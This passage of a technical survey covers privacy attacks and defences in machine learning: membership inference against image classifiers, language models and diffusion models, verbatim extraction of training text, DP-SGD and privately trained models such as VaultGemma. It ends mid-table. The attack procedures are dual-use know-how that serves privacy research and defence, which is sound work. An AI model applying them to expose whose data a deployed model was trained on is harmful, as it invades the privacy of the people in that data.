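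The small datasets also put the transformers at a disadvantage. Swin-T reached only 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same architecture on ImageNet, as is usual in practice, because it did poorly when trained from scratch. It then reached 85 per cent.

The team trained all the models in the Swin comparison to more than 99 per cent training accuracy, so they also overfitted heavily. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Heavy overfitting makes leakage easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues report that transformers leaked more than CNNs even when the accuracy gaps were equal.

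However, equal accuracy gaps don't guarantee equal overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two ways and obtained accuracy gaps of 6.3 and 4.7 points. The average loss on test images was 71 times the loss on training images for the first model, but only 1.9 times for the second. LiRA exploits the model's confidence, so it was far more successful against the first. In the earlier comparison, the losses of ResNet-50 and Swin-T also had different distributions, so the two models may have overfitted to different degrees despite their matched accuracy gaps.

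Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments also show how much the training recipe can affect the results. They started from LiRA's original recipe, added standard measures against overfitting, such as CutMix, dropout and stronger weight decay, and then added pretraining on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy and LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Recipe | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 LiRA | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 LiRA |
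|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| Less overfitting and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

All of these models are CNNs. The pretrained ones use a different network, EfficientNet-V2, but a pretrained ResNet-18 resisted LiRA about as well. Changing the training recipe therefore changed the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 20, whereas switching from a ResNet to a Swin transformer changed it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 on either dataset.

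Chen and colleagues found a case where the transformer leaked less. On CIFAR-100, LiRA was right 74.5 per cent of the time on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, which had an accuracy gap of 38.0 points, and 64.1 per cent of the time on the pretrained Swin-T, which had a gap of 13.6 points. A simple four-layer CNN with a gap of 16.2 points leaked about as much as Swin-T, with an attack accuracy of 63.7 per cent, so the gap predicted leakage better here than the type of network did.

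That comparison favours the transformer, because only Swin-T was pretrained. Chen and colleagues separately fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, and neither pretrained model was consistently easier to attack. LiRA did better on Swin-T (64.1 per cent against 59.9), as did an attack based on the entropy of the class scores (67.9 against 58.2). Two newer attacks, RMIA (65.9 against 62.4) and Quantile MIA (72.6 against 65.2), did better on the ResNet-50. The study trained only five imitation models for attacks that needed them, so its LiRA figures probably understate what a well-resourced attacker could do.

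On present evidence, a transformer trained from scratch on a small dataset is likely to leak somewhat more about its training data than a CNN trained in the same way. The owner of a pretrained model would learn more about leakage from how closely the model fits its fine-tuning data than from its architecture. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest measuring this fit by dividing the average test loss by the average training loss, which doesn't require running an attack.

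### How much a positive result tells the attacker

As with Neural Cleanse's false alarms, most accusations can be wrong if few of the candidates were in the training data. If π is the share of candidates who were, the share of accusations that are correct is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Most studies set π to 50 per cent. With a more realistic 1 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the three CIFAR-10 recipes give precisions of 51, 22 and 5 per cent.

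An attacker can choose a stricter threshold, but has to set it using imitation models because outsiders don't know which records the real model trained on. Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, but the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent and varied widely. With π at 1 per cent, about two-thirds of the accusations were correct. Repeating the attack with new random seeds also flagged quite different sets of records at very strict thresholds, although the overall ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable.

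These results apply to attackers who see only the model's outputs. Access to the weights had added little in most earlier studies, but *LeakBoost* reports a large gain. Its attack starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model's internal activations resemble those for the candidate image. It then passes the resulting image to an existing gradient-based detector. On CIFAR classifiers, this raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62, little better than guessing, to 0.81–0.88. The gains were especially large on a small ViT and on AlexNet, a CNN, so they don't point to a weakness specific to transformers. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on a reassuring LiRA result alone.

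### Why one pass over the data weakens the signal

The image classifiers in the Swin comparison were trained on each picture 300 times, whereas developers of large language models commonly make a single pass over a vast text collection. In a single pass, each text contributes to just one update, alongside the rest of its batch, and later updates can overwrite its effect. In LiRA's terms, μ_in and μ_out move closer together while the random variation between models remains.

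*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LiRA still works on language models. Earlier attacks on large language models had mostly avoided training imitation models and often did no better than guessing, which left open whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard. The team trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text and used 128 imitation models for each attack. They trained each model for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

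| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. If all texts were equally exposed, the AUC would equal Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between μ_in and μ_out in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.70 would then mean that a text's presence in the training data shifts its score by about 0.7 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.55 would mean a shift of less than 0.2. The AUC of 0.976 for Swin-T on CIFAR-100 would correspond to a shift of 2.8.

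Hayes and colleagues were surprised to find no steady trend. They had expected similar results at every model size because the training data grew in proportion to the model. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. Large language models are therefore hard to attack because they are trained on so much data, not because they are large.

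Repeating training data makes the attack easier. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it, which takes the same amount of computing. Over ten passes, the AUC against a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.57 to 0.80. At very low false-positive rates, though, the extra passes didn't reliably help the attack and sometimes made it worse. Texts used late in training were easier to identify than those used early, and longer texts tended to be easier than short ones.

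These findings suggest that fine-tuning data is more exposed than pretraining data, because fine-tuning comes last and often involves several passes over a small dataset. They are only a rough guide to the largest commercial models, which have many times more parameters than any model in the experiment.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models, using attacks much weaker than LiRA. Hayes and colleagues, citing a series of critiques, attribute these results to flawed test sets. Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers counted texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and texts from after it as non-members.

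Texts from different periods differ in many ways besides membership. Suppose that 60 per cent of the newer texts mention a year or an event after the cut-off and none of the older ones do. A program that labels every such text a non-member, and can't tell the rest apart, would have an AUC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 without querying the model. A membership attack tested on these texts may be detecting the same differences in topic and vocabulary.

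A sound test of a membership attack needs members and non-members from the same source, separated at random. Hayes and colleagues drew twice as many texts as they needed and trained each model on a random half. In such controlled tests, the weaker attacks often barely beat guessing. Only someone who controls the training can arrange this split, so outsiders usually can't measure how often an attack on a commercial model is wrong. They can still check whether the two groups of texts can be told apart without the model. If so, a successful attack on the same texts doesn't prove that the model reveals membership.

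The problem doesn't affect the CIFAR experiments, which also split one dataset at random. But anyone who moves a membership attack from an image benchmark to a commercial language model no longer has the random split, the small dataset or the repeated training passes.

### Verbatim extraction

Extraction aims to make a model produce its training text word for word. In the usual test, the attacker enters the first 50 tokens of a document and checks whether the model continues with the next 50. Membership inference depends on how much training on a text changed the model's output, whereas extraction depends on the absolute probability the model assigns to the text. The two therefore measure different things, although researchers have often treated them as signs of the same memorisation.

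Suppose that training on a rare paragraph raises the probability that a model generates it from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. This ten-billion-fold increase could reveal that the paragraph was in the training data, but the model would still practically never write it. By contrast, a model could recite a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages. A membership attack on any one of those pages would fail, because removing that page from the training data would change almost nothing.

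Hayes and colleagues compared the two attacks on a 140-million-parameter model. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The team then calculated how many attempts an attacker would need to extract each one. If the model produces the right continuation with probability q, the number of attempts needed for a 90 per cent chance of success is

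n = log(0.1)/log(1 − q)

Even for the most extractable member, q was only about 1 in 100,000, so n was about 230,000. The attack correctly identified hundreds of training texts, but none was realistically extractable.

This result comes from a small model after one training pass, and larger models can behave very differently. Hayes and colleagues cite other work that extracted training data from production language models and pieces of copyrighted books from models with public weights. A developer therefore can't treat weak results from a membership attack as evidence that a model won't reproduce its training data, and has to test for extraction directly. For an outsider, a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces word for word is much better evidence of what it trained on than a membership score, because the chance of coincidence is negligible.

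## Differential privacy and other privacy defences on large models

Differential privacy provably limits how much any training record can affect a model. The proof holds for both transformers and CNNs, but the loss of accuracy and the extra computation depend heavily on the model. Other defences have no such proof and only seem to stop known attacks, so they have to be tested on each kind of model. The strongest tests so far used only CNNs.

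### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose datasets, D and D′, differ in one record. Training is random, so each run could produce many different models. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget (smaller is stricter), not the limit on pixel changes from earlier sections. The term δ allows for rare failures and should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

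The definition directly limits membership inference. If S contains the models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain record, then

TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a privacy budget (ε) of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27 per cent, and a budget of 2 to 0.74 per cent. With a budget of 8, exp(ε) is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee does not rule out an attacker identifying almost every member. Many published results use a budget of 8, so any reassurance they offer comes mainly from measured leakage, which is usually far below the limit.

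The guarantee covers every record, however unusual. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the developer trained the model, and nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it.

### One update of DP-SGD

DP-SGD achieves this by changing how each training update uses the gradients:

1. Draw a random batch of about B records.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record separately.
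3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the weights w.

As a formula, with ξ standing for standard Gaussian noise, the update is

w ← w − (η/B) (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σCξ)

Suppose a model has two weights, currently (1, 1), and a batch contains two records, with C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1. The first record's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The second is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (0.5, −1.2), the noisy sum is (1.4, −0.8) and the new weights are (0.93, 1.04). Without noise they would have been (0.955, 0.98), so the noise made the second weight rise instead of fall.

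When each record's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of 1, removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length 1 at most, which the added noise can hide. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, but the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be hundreds of times longer than the sum of two. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

Every training update uses some of the privacy budget. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total used from the noise level, the share of the data in each batch and the number of updates. With a fixed budget, more updates require more noise in each.

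None of this depends on what kind of network produced the gradients, so the same proof covers ResNet-18 and a transformer if the code does what the proof assumes, which is not guaranteed. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn that privacy proofs are notoriously prone to bugs. Their public leaderboard lists every result as unverified until someone has reproduced it and checked the proof.

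The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. CheXpert, one of the datasets Mokhtari and colleagues recommend, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients. If each image counts as a record, a patient with four images gets a weaker guarantee of about 4ε.

### How the architecture affects private training

Batch normalisation breaks the privacy proof because it makes each record's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. Removing one record could move every other clipped gradient by as much as 2C, so in a batch of 1,000 the sum could change by nearly 2,000C instead of at most C. Private CNNs therefore need an alternative such as group normalisation, which uses values from only one image at a time. Standard transformers don't use batch normalisation, so they need no change.

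In DP-SGD, the noise along any single direction, including the direction that reduces the loss, has a standard deviation of σC however many weights are trained. But the whole noise vector has a typical length of σC√p, where p is the number of trained weights. Going from a million weights to a billion makes it about 32 times longer, while no clipped gradient can be longer than C. Several researchers concluded from this that large models were inherently unsuited to DP-SGD, but the additional noise does harm only if the model's output is sensitive to the additional directions.

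Storing a gradient for every record takes a lot of memory. For a base-size ViT with 85 million weights, each gradient occupies about 340 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) found that a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory could handle only about 50 images at once with a standard private optimiser. Compressing the gradients raised the limit to about 165 images but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.5 points.

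Another solution, ghost clipping, avoids storing the separate gradients at all. It comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021). Clipping requires only the length of each gradient. For a linear layer, let the matrix A hold the layer's inputs at each of T tokens and let G hold the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient is AᵀG, and its squared length is

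‖AᵀG‖² = Σ (AAᵀ) ∘ (GGᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and the sum runs over all of them. The matrices on the right have T² entries each, however many weights the layer has. A second pass then multiplies each record's loss by the right factor, and ordinary training code produces the clipped sum.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 1,024 tokens, this takes about 2 million numbers per record instead of 17 million. At 100,000 tokens it would take 20 billion, so the trick no longer helps. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient's length from random projections instead, so memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. The paper extends the privacy proof to allow for estimates that are too low, and the method needed little additional noise. When used to fine-tune Llama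 3.2 1B on long texts, it saved up to 40 per cent of memory without reducing performance.

### From small networks to pretrained transformers

Researchers in 2020 were pessimistic about private training. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) reported that, on complex tasks, settings that preserved accuracy gave little privacy, and strong privacy made the models useless. Many researchers responded by designing networks specifically for private training or by training fewer weights. One such network, the ScatterNet, uses fixed, hand-designed filters in place of learned ones.

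De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that ordinary large networks could do better. They trained a 40-layer Wide-ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) using large batches and group normalisation. They also averaged each image's gradient over several augmented copies before clipping it, which steadies the gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee. The table includes their main results and, in the fourth row, a result they report from another team.

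| Model | Pretraining | Private data | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | None | CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 71.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | None | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4% |
| Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.7% |
| Large ViT | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 variant | None | ImageNet | 8 | 32.4% |
| NFNet-F3, a large CNN | JFT-4B, a Google image collection | ImageNet | 8 | 86.7% |

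Pretraining made far more difference than architecture. With a privacy budget of 1, the Wide-ResNet reached only 56.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without pretraining. A pretrained model already has useful features, so it needs fewer private updates and each can use more of the budget. The large ViT was two points ahead of the pretrained Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and nearly 13 points ahead on CIFAR-100 (83.0 per cent compared with 70.3). The ViT's size and training may explain some of that lead.

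Larger transformers seem to do better under private fine-tuning. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports that the best of three private fine-tuning methods brought DeiT-Tiny to 93.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 8. The large ViT did better with a budget of only 1. This contradicts the prediction, based on the length of the noise vector, that larger models would do worse.

Models trained privately from scratch are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. The 32.4 per cent on ImageNet compares with about 77 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. *DP-MicroAdam* lists its training time as four days on 32 H100 processors. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses the Wide-ResNet results as its CIFAR-10 baseline. Its method reaches 83.0 per cent with a privacy budget of 1, but it protects only the images, a weaker guarantee than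 protecting the labels as well.

### Private fine-tuning of language models

The same happened with language models. The review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers had fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three early transformers, with differential privacy and only modest losses in performance. The private Llama film-review classifier described earlier lost at most two points of accuracy with a privacy budget of 8.

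These losses look modest partly because of how researchers measured them. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles from their titles alone, split the output into single claims and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. The table shows the share of claims that the real articles supported, for articles created after GPT-J's pretraining data was collected. Some of the science concepts had probably appeared in other pretraining sources, which would explain the higher scores on science.

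| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, budget of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, budget of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With a privacy budget of 8, GPT-J learned almost no facts about the AI topics, many of which emerged after its pretraining ended. Yet the private models often had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. Private fine-tuning therefore seems better suited to teaching a model a task or style than new facts.

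Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with differential privacy spread their probability over more candidate words, which may be why they state falsehoods instead of leaving facts out. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With privacy budgets of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those repeated 60 times in each of 15 passes. But the facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, and DP-SGD does much better with large datasets, so these thresholds are weak evidence of what would happen with a corpus of millions of documents.

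In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage remains. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a language model with public pretraining data, and attacked it with RMIA, a newer membership attack that compares the target with a similar model trained on other records. Without differential privacy, the attack's AUC was close to 1. With a privacy budget of 8, it averaged 0.73 on data unlike the pretraining data and 0.78 on data like it. Marek and colleagues conclude that similarity to the pretraining data increases the risk. But when they trained only the last layer, the AUC was higher on unlike data (0.87) than on similar data (0.70).

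The results for a budget of 0.1 need particular caution. Swapping a member for a non-member changes one record, or two if the definition counts a removal and an addition separately, so a valid guarantee with that budget limits the AUC to about 0.55. RMIA exceeded this limit, averaging 0.61 to 0.64 and reaching 0.80 in one case. Possible causes of the excess include differences between the two groups of texts, information from the comparison model, or an error in the private training. A simpler attack, which used the original Pythia for comparison, had an AUC of 0.51, within the limit.

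Leakage also depended on the fine-tuning method. On unlike data with a privacy budget of 8, RMIA's average AUC was 0.64 for LoRA, which trained about a million weights, and 0.77 for full fine-tuning, which trained all one billion. Since LoRA also needs less memory, it is a sensible starting point for private fine-tuning.

### Language models trained privately from the start

Private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with DP-SGD from the first update, on the same kind of text as the Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy budget (ε) is 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. When it was released, it was the largest language model with public weights trained this way.

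The training settings show how much computation this takes. With a noise multiplier σ of 0.61 and a billion weights, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as the clipping limit. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 records would add up to at most 1,000 times that limit, so the team used batches of about 518,000 sequences. Over 100,000 updates, with 1,024 tokens per sequence, the model processed some 53 trillion tokens, compared with 20 billion under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Google Research's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise also makes training less stable.

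The resulting model is well behind ordinary models of its size.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap when the models wrote encyclopaedia articles. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 and 39.1 per cent for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably trained on the original articles, whereas GPT-2 predates them.

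In return, VaultGemma appears not to reproduce its training data. The team ran the extraction test described earlier on about a million training passages, and VaultGemma never produced the right continuation, even approximately, while every other Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the developers split long ones into several sequences. For text that appears in seven sequences, the budget rises to 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about a million. A fact that many documents repeat has no protection, which is intentional because the model couldn't otherwise learn anything.

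VaultGemma doesn't seem to have had a larger successor by late 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their privately pretrained model that September. Google's published follow-up, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presents the software used for VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

Some developers may not need protection as strong as DP-SGD's. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the weights, whereas many deployed language models reveal only their outputs. Adding noise to the outputs instead might reduce accuracy less, but it doesn't protect the training data if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

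### Whether public data is really public

Most of the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned model comes from its public pretraining data, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such a model private. Text and photographs scraped from the web may be sensitive even though anyone can access them, for instance if someone else posted them. If a model labelled "private" output a person's address from a web page, people might stop trusting differential privacy altogether.

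They also doubt that the benchmark results would hold for sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday objects, so pretraining on one helps with the other, but neither looks much like sensitive data such as retinal scans. The models that benefit most from pretraining are also too large for people to run themselves, so users would have to send their private data to a company.

One reply is that the guarantee still holds for the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patient notes with differential privacy, the model reveals little about whether any particular note was included, whatever it memorised in pretraining. Sinha describes the purpose as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset. This answers the objection if developers say exactly which data they protected, but it doesn't protect people whose data was used in pretraining.

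Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing different pretraining data. Mokhtari and colleagues first train a network on images that are generated by random processes and so contain nobody's data. Their method beat the earlier Wide-ResNet results on CIFAR-10, though classifying those images is a much easier task than pretraining a language model. To address the doubt about benchmarks, they recommend testing private classifiers on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and reporting results with and without public data.

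### Defences without guarantees

Because DP-SGD reduces accuracy, researchers have proposed many defences that aim only to stop practical attacks. Output masking hides or distorts the model's confidence scores. Adversarial regularisation penalises the classifier during training when a simulated membership attacker succeeds. Distillation trains one model on the private data and a second on the first model's outputs.

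Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five privacy defences on CIFAR-10. They left out adversarial regularisation and an early form of output masking because other researchers had already broken both.

Aerni and colleagues' main criticism of the usual tests is that they average over all records. A "defence" that revealed whether one particular person was in the training data, and nothing about anyone else, would look almost perfectly private on a dataset of 50,000 records, yet that person would have no privacy. Real models have a milder version of this problem. Using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, Aerni and colleagues ran the membership-inference attack LiRA on each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it identified about 4 per cent of training images overall, but it identified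 the most vulnerable image 99.9 per cent of the time. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries, records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, in the training data of 64 models. Each canary was in half of the models. They chose the canaries, and where necessary the attack, to suit the defence:

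- HAMP randomises the model's confidence but keeps the order of the classes. LiRA identified only 2.1 per cent of ordinary training images. An attack that ignored confidence, and checked only whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image, did almost three times as well.
- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and its final model learns about each image only from those that hadn't trained on it. But a model that trained on a near-duplicate can pass on what it learned. The attack identified 13.8 per cent of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7 per cent when the data could also contain a copy of the canary.
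- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private defences when averaged over ordinary images, but the attack identified 72.2 per cent of mislabelled canaries.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels make poor canaries. Aerni and colleagues used images from outside CIFAR-10 and attacked the network's internal features directly, which identified up to 65 per cent of them.

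The fifth defence, RelaxLoss, stops the training loss from falling below a set level, and it also leaked heavily on mislabelled images.

Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and gave up any meaningful privacy guarantee. One version reached 88 per cent accuracy with a privacy budget above 3,000. HAMP, the most private of the five defences, leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. Another version reached 91 per cent with a budget above 100 million, and defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Clipping probably explains part of DP-SGD's lower leakage, since it stops an odd or mislabelled image from having an unusually large effect on the weights, whatever the budget.

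DP-SGD no longer protected the canaries well when the model reached about 92 per cent accuracy. A model may have to memorise some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly. If so, no defence could achieve the highest accuracy and keep every record private.

Aerni and colleagues tested only CNNs, either a Wide-ResNet or a ResNet-18. The later benchmark by Marek and colleagues covers language models, but only differentially private defences. Neither study shows how HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA or data-free distillation would perform on a transformer.

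Some of the weaknesses should carry over to transformers, because they don't depend on convolution. Hiding a transformer's confidence still leaves its predicted labels visible. SELENA's problem with near-duplicates could be worse for web text, which contains many copies of the same passages. Data-free distillation is harder to predict, because it can generate synthetic images by matching the first model's batch-normalisation statistics, which a standard transformer doesn't have. Testing any of these defences on a language model would require new canaries, such as random strings, because ordinary text has no labels that could be wrong.

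## Attacks and defences on diffusion models

Most of the methods described so far change a classifier's label, compare its confidence scores, or use a trigger to make it output a chosen class. A diffusion model outputs an image, so an attacker has to find something else to measure or control. The model also runs its network many times to make each image, and an attack that works at one step may fail at the others.

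Many diffusion models present attackers with a further obstacle, an encoder between the image and the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known family with public weights, the encoder compresses the image into a latent, and the network denoises the latent instead of the pixels. An attacker who alters the pixels can therefore affect the denoiser only through the encoder.

### The denoising loss as a membership signal

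A diffusion model's noise estimates should be slightly more accurate for its training images than for others, so an attacker can use the denoising loss where a classifier would supply its confidence. The simplest attack tests this directly:

1. Mix the candidate image x with random noise ε at a chosen step t, in the same proportions as in training.
2. Run the model on the result and record its noise estimate ε̂.
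3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the squared errors.
4. Flag the image as a training image if the average is below a threshold.

The score is the training loss, measured on one image:

ℓ(x, t) = average over ε of ‖ε − ε̂(√aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε, t)‖²

The attacker has to feed the network a noisy image at a particular step. Anyone can do this with downloaded weights, but not through a service that accepts only prompts.

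The attack's success depends heavily on the diffusion step at which the loss is measured. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran LiRA with the denoising loss in place of confidence. The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. They suggest that denoising is too easy at earlier steps, and too hard at later ones, to distinguish training images from others. At step 100, the attack identified 71 per cent of training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for the best classifiers. Averaging over several noise draws and mirrored copies of the image raised the true-positive rate from 7 to 44 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

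Diffusion models may leak more than classifiers partly because developers train them for longer. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) lists a common set-up with up to 4,096 passes over CIFAR-10 images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as training continued and the pictures improved.

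LiRA's imitation models take a lot of computing, so other researchers looked for attacks that need only the target. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) first tried attacks designed for older image generators in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* Four attacks that used only generated pictures were right 50.5 to 54.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 50. Such attacks generally assume that a generator's pictures resemble its training images more than they resemble other images of the same kind. Duan and colleagues checked this with FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, and found almost no difference (9.66 for the training images and 9.85 for the other images).

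The SecMI attack removes the randomness from the denoising loss. It uses the model's noise estimates to move an image to diffusion step 100, then moves it one step further and back, and measures how much the result differs from the image at step 100. SecMI had an AUC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and identified 9.1 per cent of training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

SecMI applies one threshold to every image, although some are easier to denoise than others, whereas LiRA gives each image its own baseline. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, get a baseline from the target model itself by comparing the loss at one noise level t* with the losses at a lower level t₁ and a higher level t₂:

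r(x) = log ℓ(x, t*) − ½ [log ℓ(x, t₁) + log ℓ(x, t₂)]

Suppose an easy image from outside the training data has losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 at the three levels, and a difficult training image has losses of 0.02, 0.032 and 0.08. The training image has the higher loss at the middle level, so a threshold between the two middle losses would misclassify both images. But r is zero for the outside image and −0.22 for the training image, because only the training image's middle loss is below the geometric mean of its other two. This attack identified 62.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, twice as many as the best earlier attack in the comparison. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) reports improvements of up to threefold over earlier attacks, with as few as two queries per image.

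Results on small models vary between studies. Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 for SecMI on Tiny ImageNet and STL10-U, a set of unlabelled photographs. Joseph and Hoshen used SecMI's official protocol on the same datasets and measured 0.66 to 0.68. Differences in how the teams trained their models are a likely reason.

### Membership tests on Stable Diffusion

SecMI also seemed to work on the full-size Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an AUC of 0.71. However, Duan and colleagues took the training images from LAION, the web collection used to train the model, and the non-training images from MS-COCO, a separate set of everyday photographs. Test sets with this flaw had already misled researchers working on language models.

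Liang and You showed that the LAION and MS-COCO images are easy to tell apart. They trained an image classifier on examples from both sets, without using Stable Diffusion. On new images, it identified 90 per cent of the LAION images and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the MS-COCO images as LAION. They then tested three denoising-loss attacks on better-matched sets, and the table gives the AUC of each attack. CommonCanvas-XL and Kohaku-XL use SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion design.

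| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5, unmatched images | Stable Diffusion 1.5, matched images | CommonCanvas-XL, nearly matched | Kohaku-XL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
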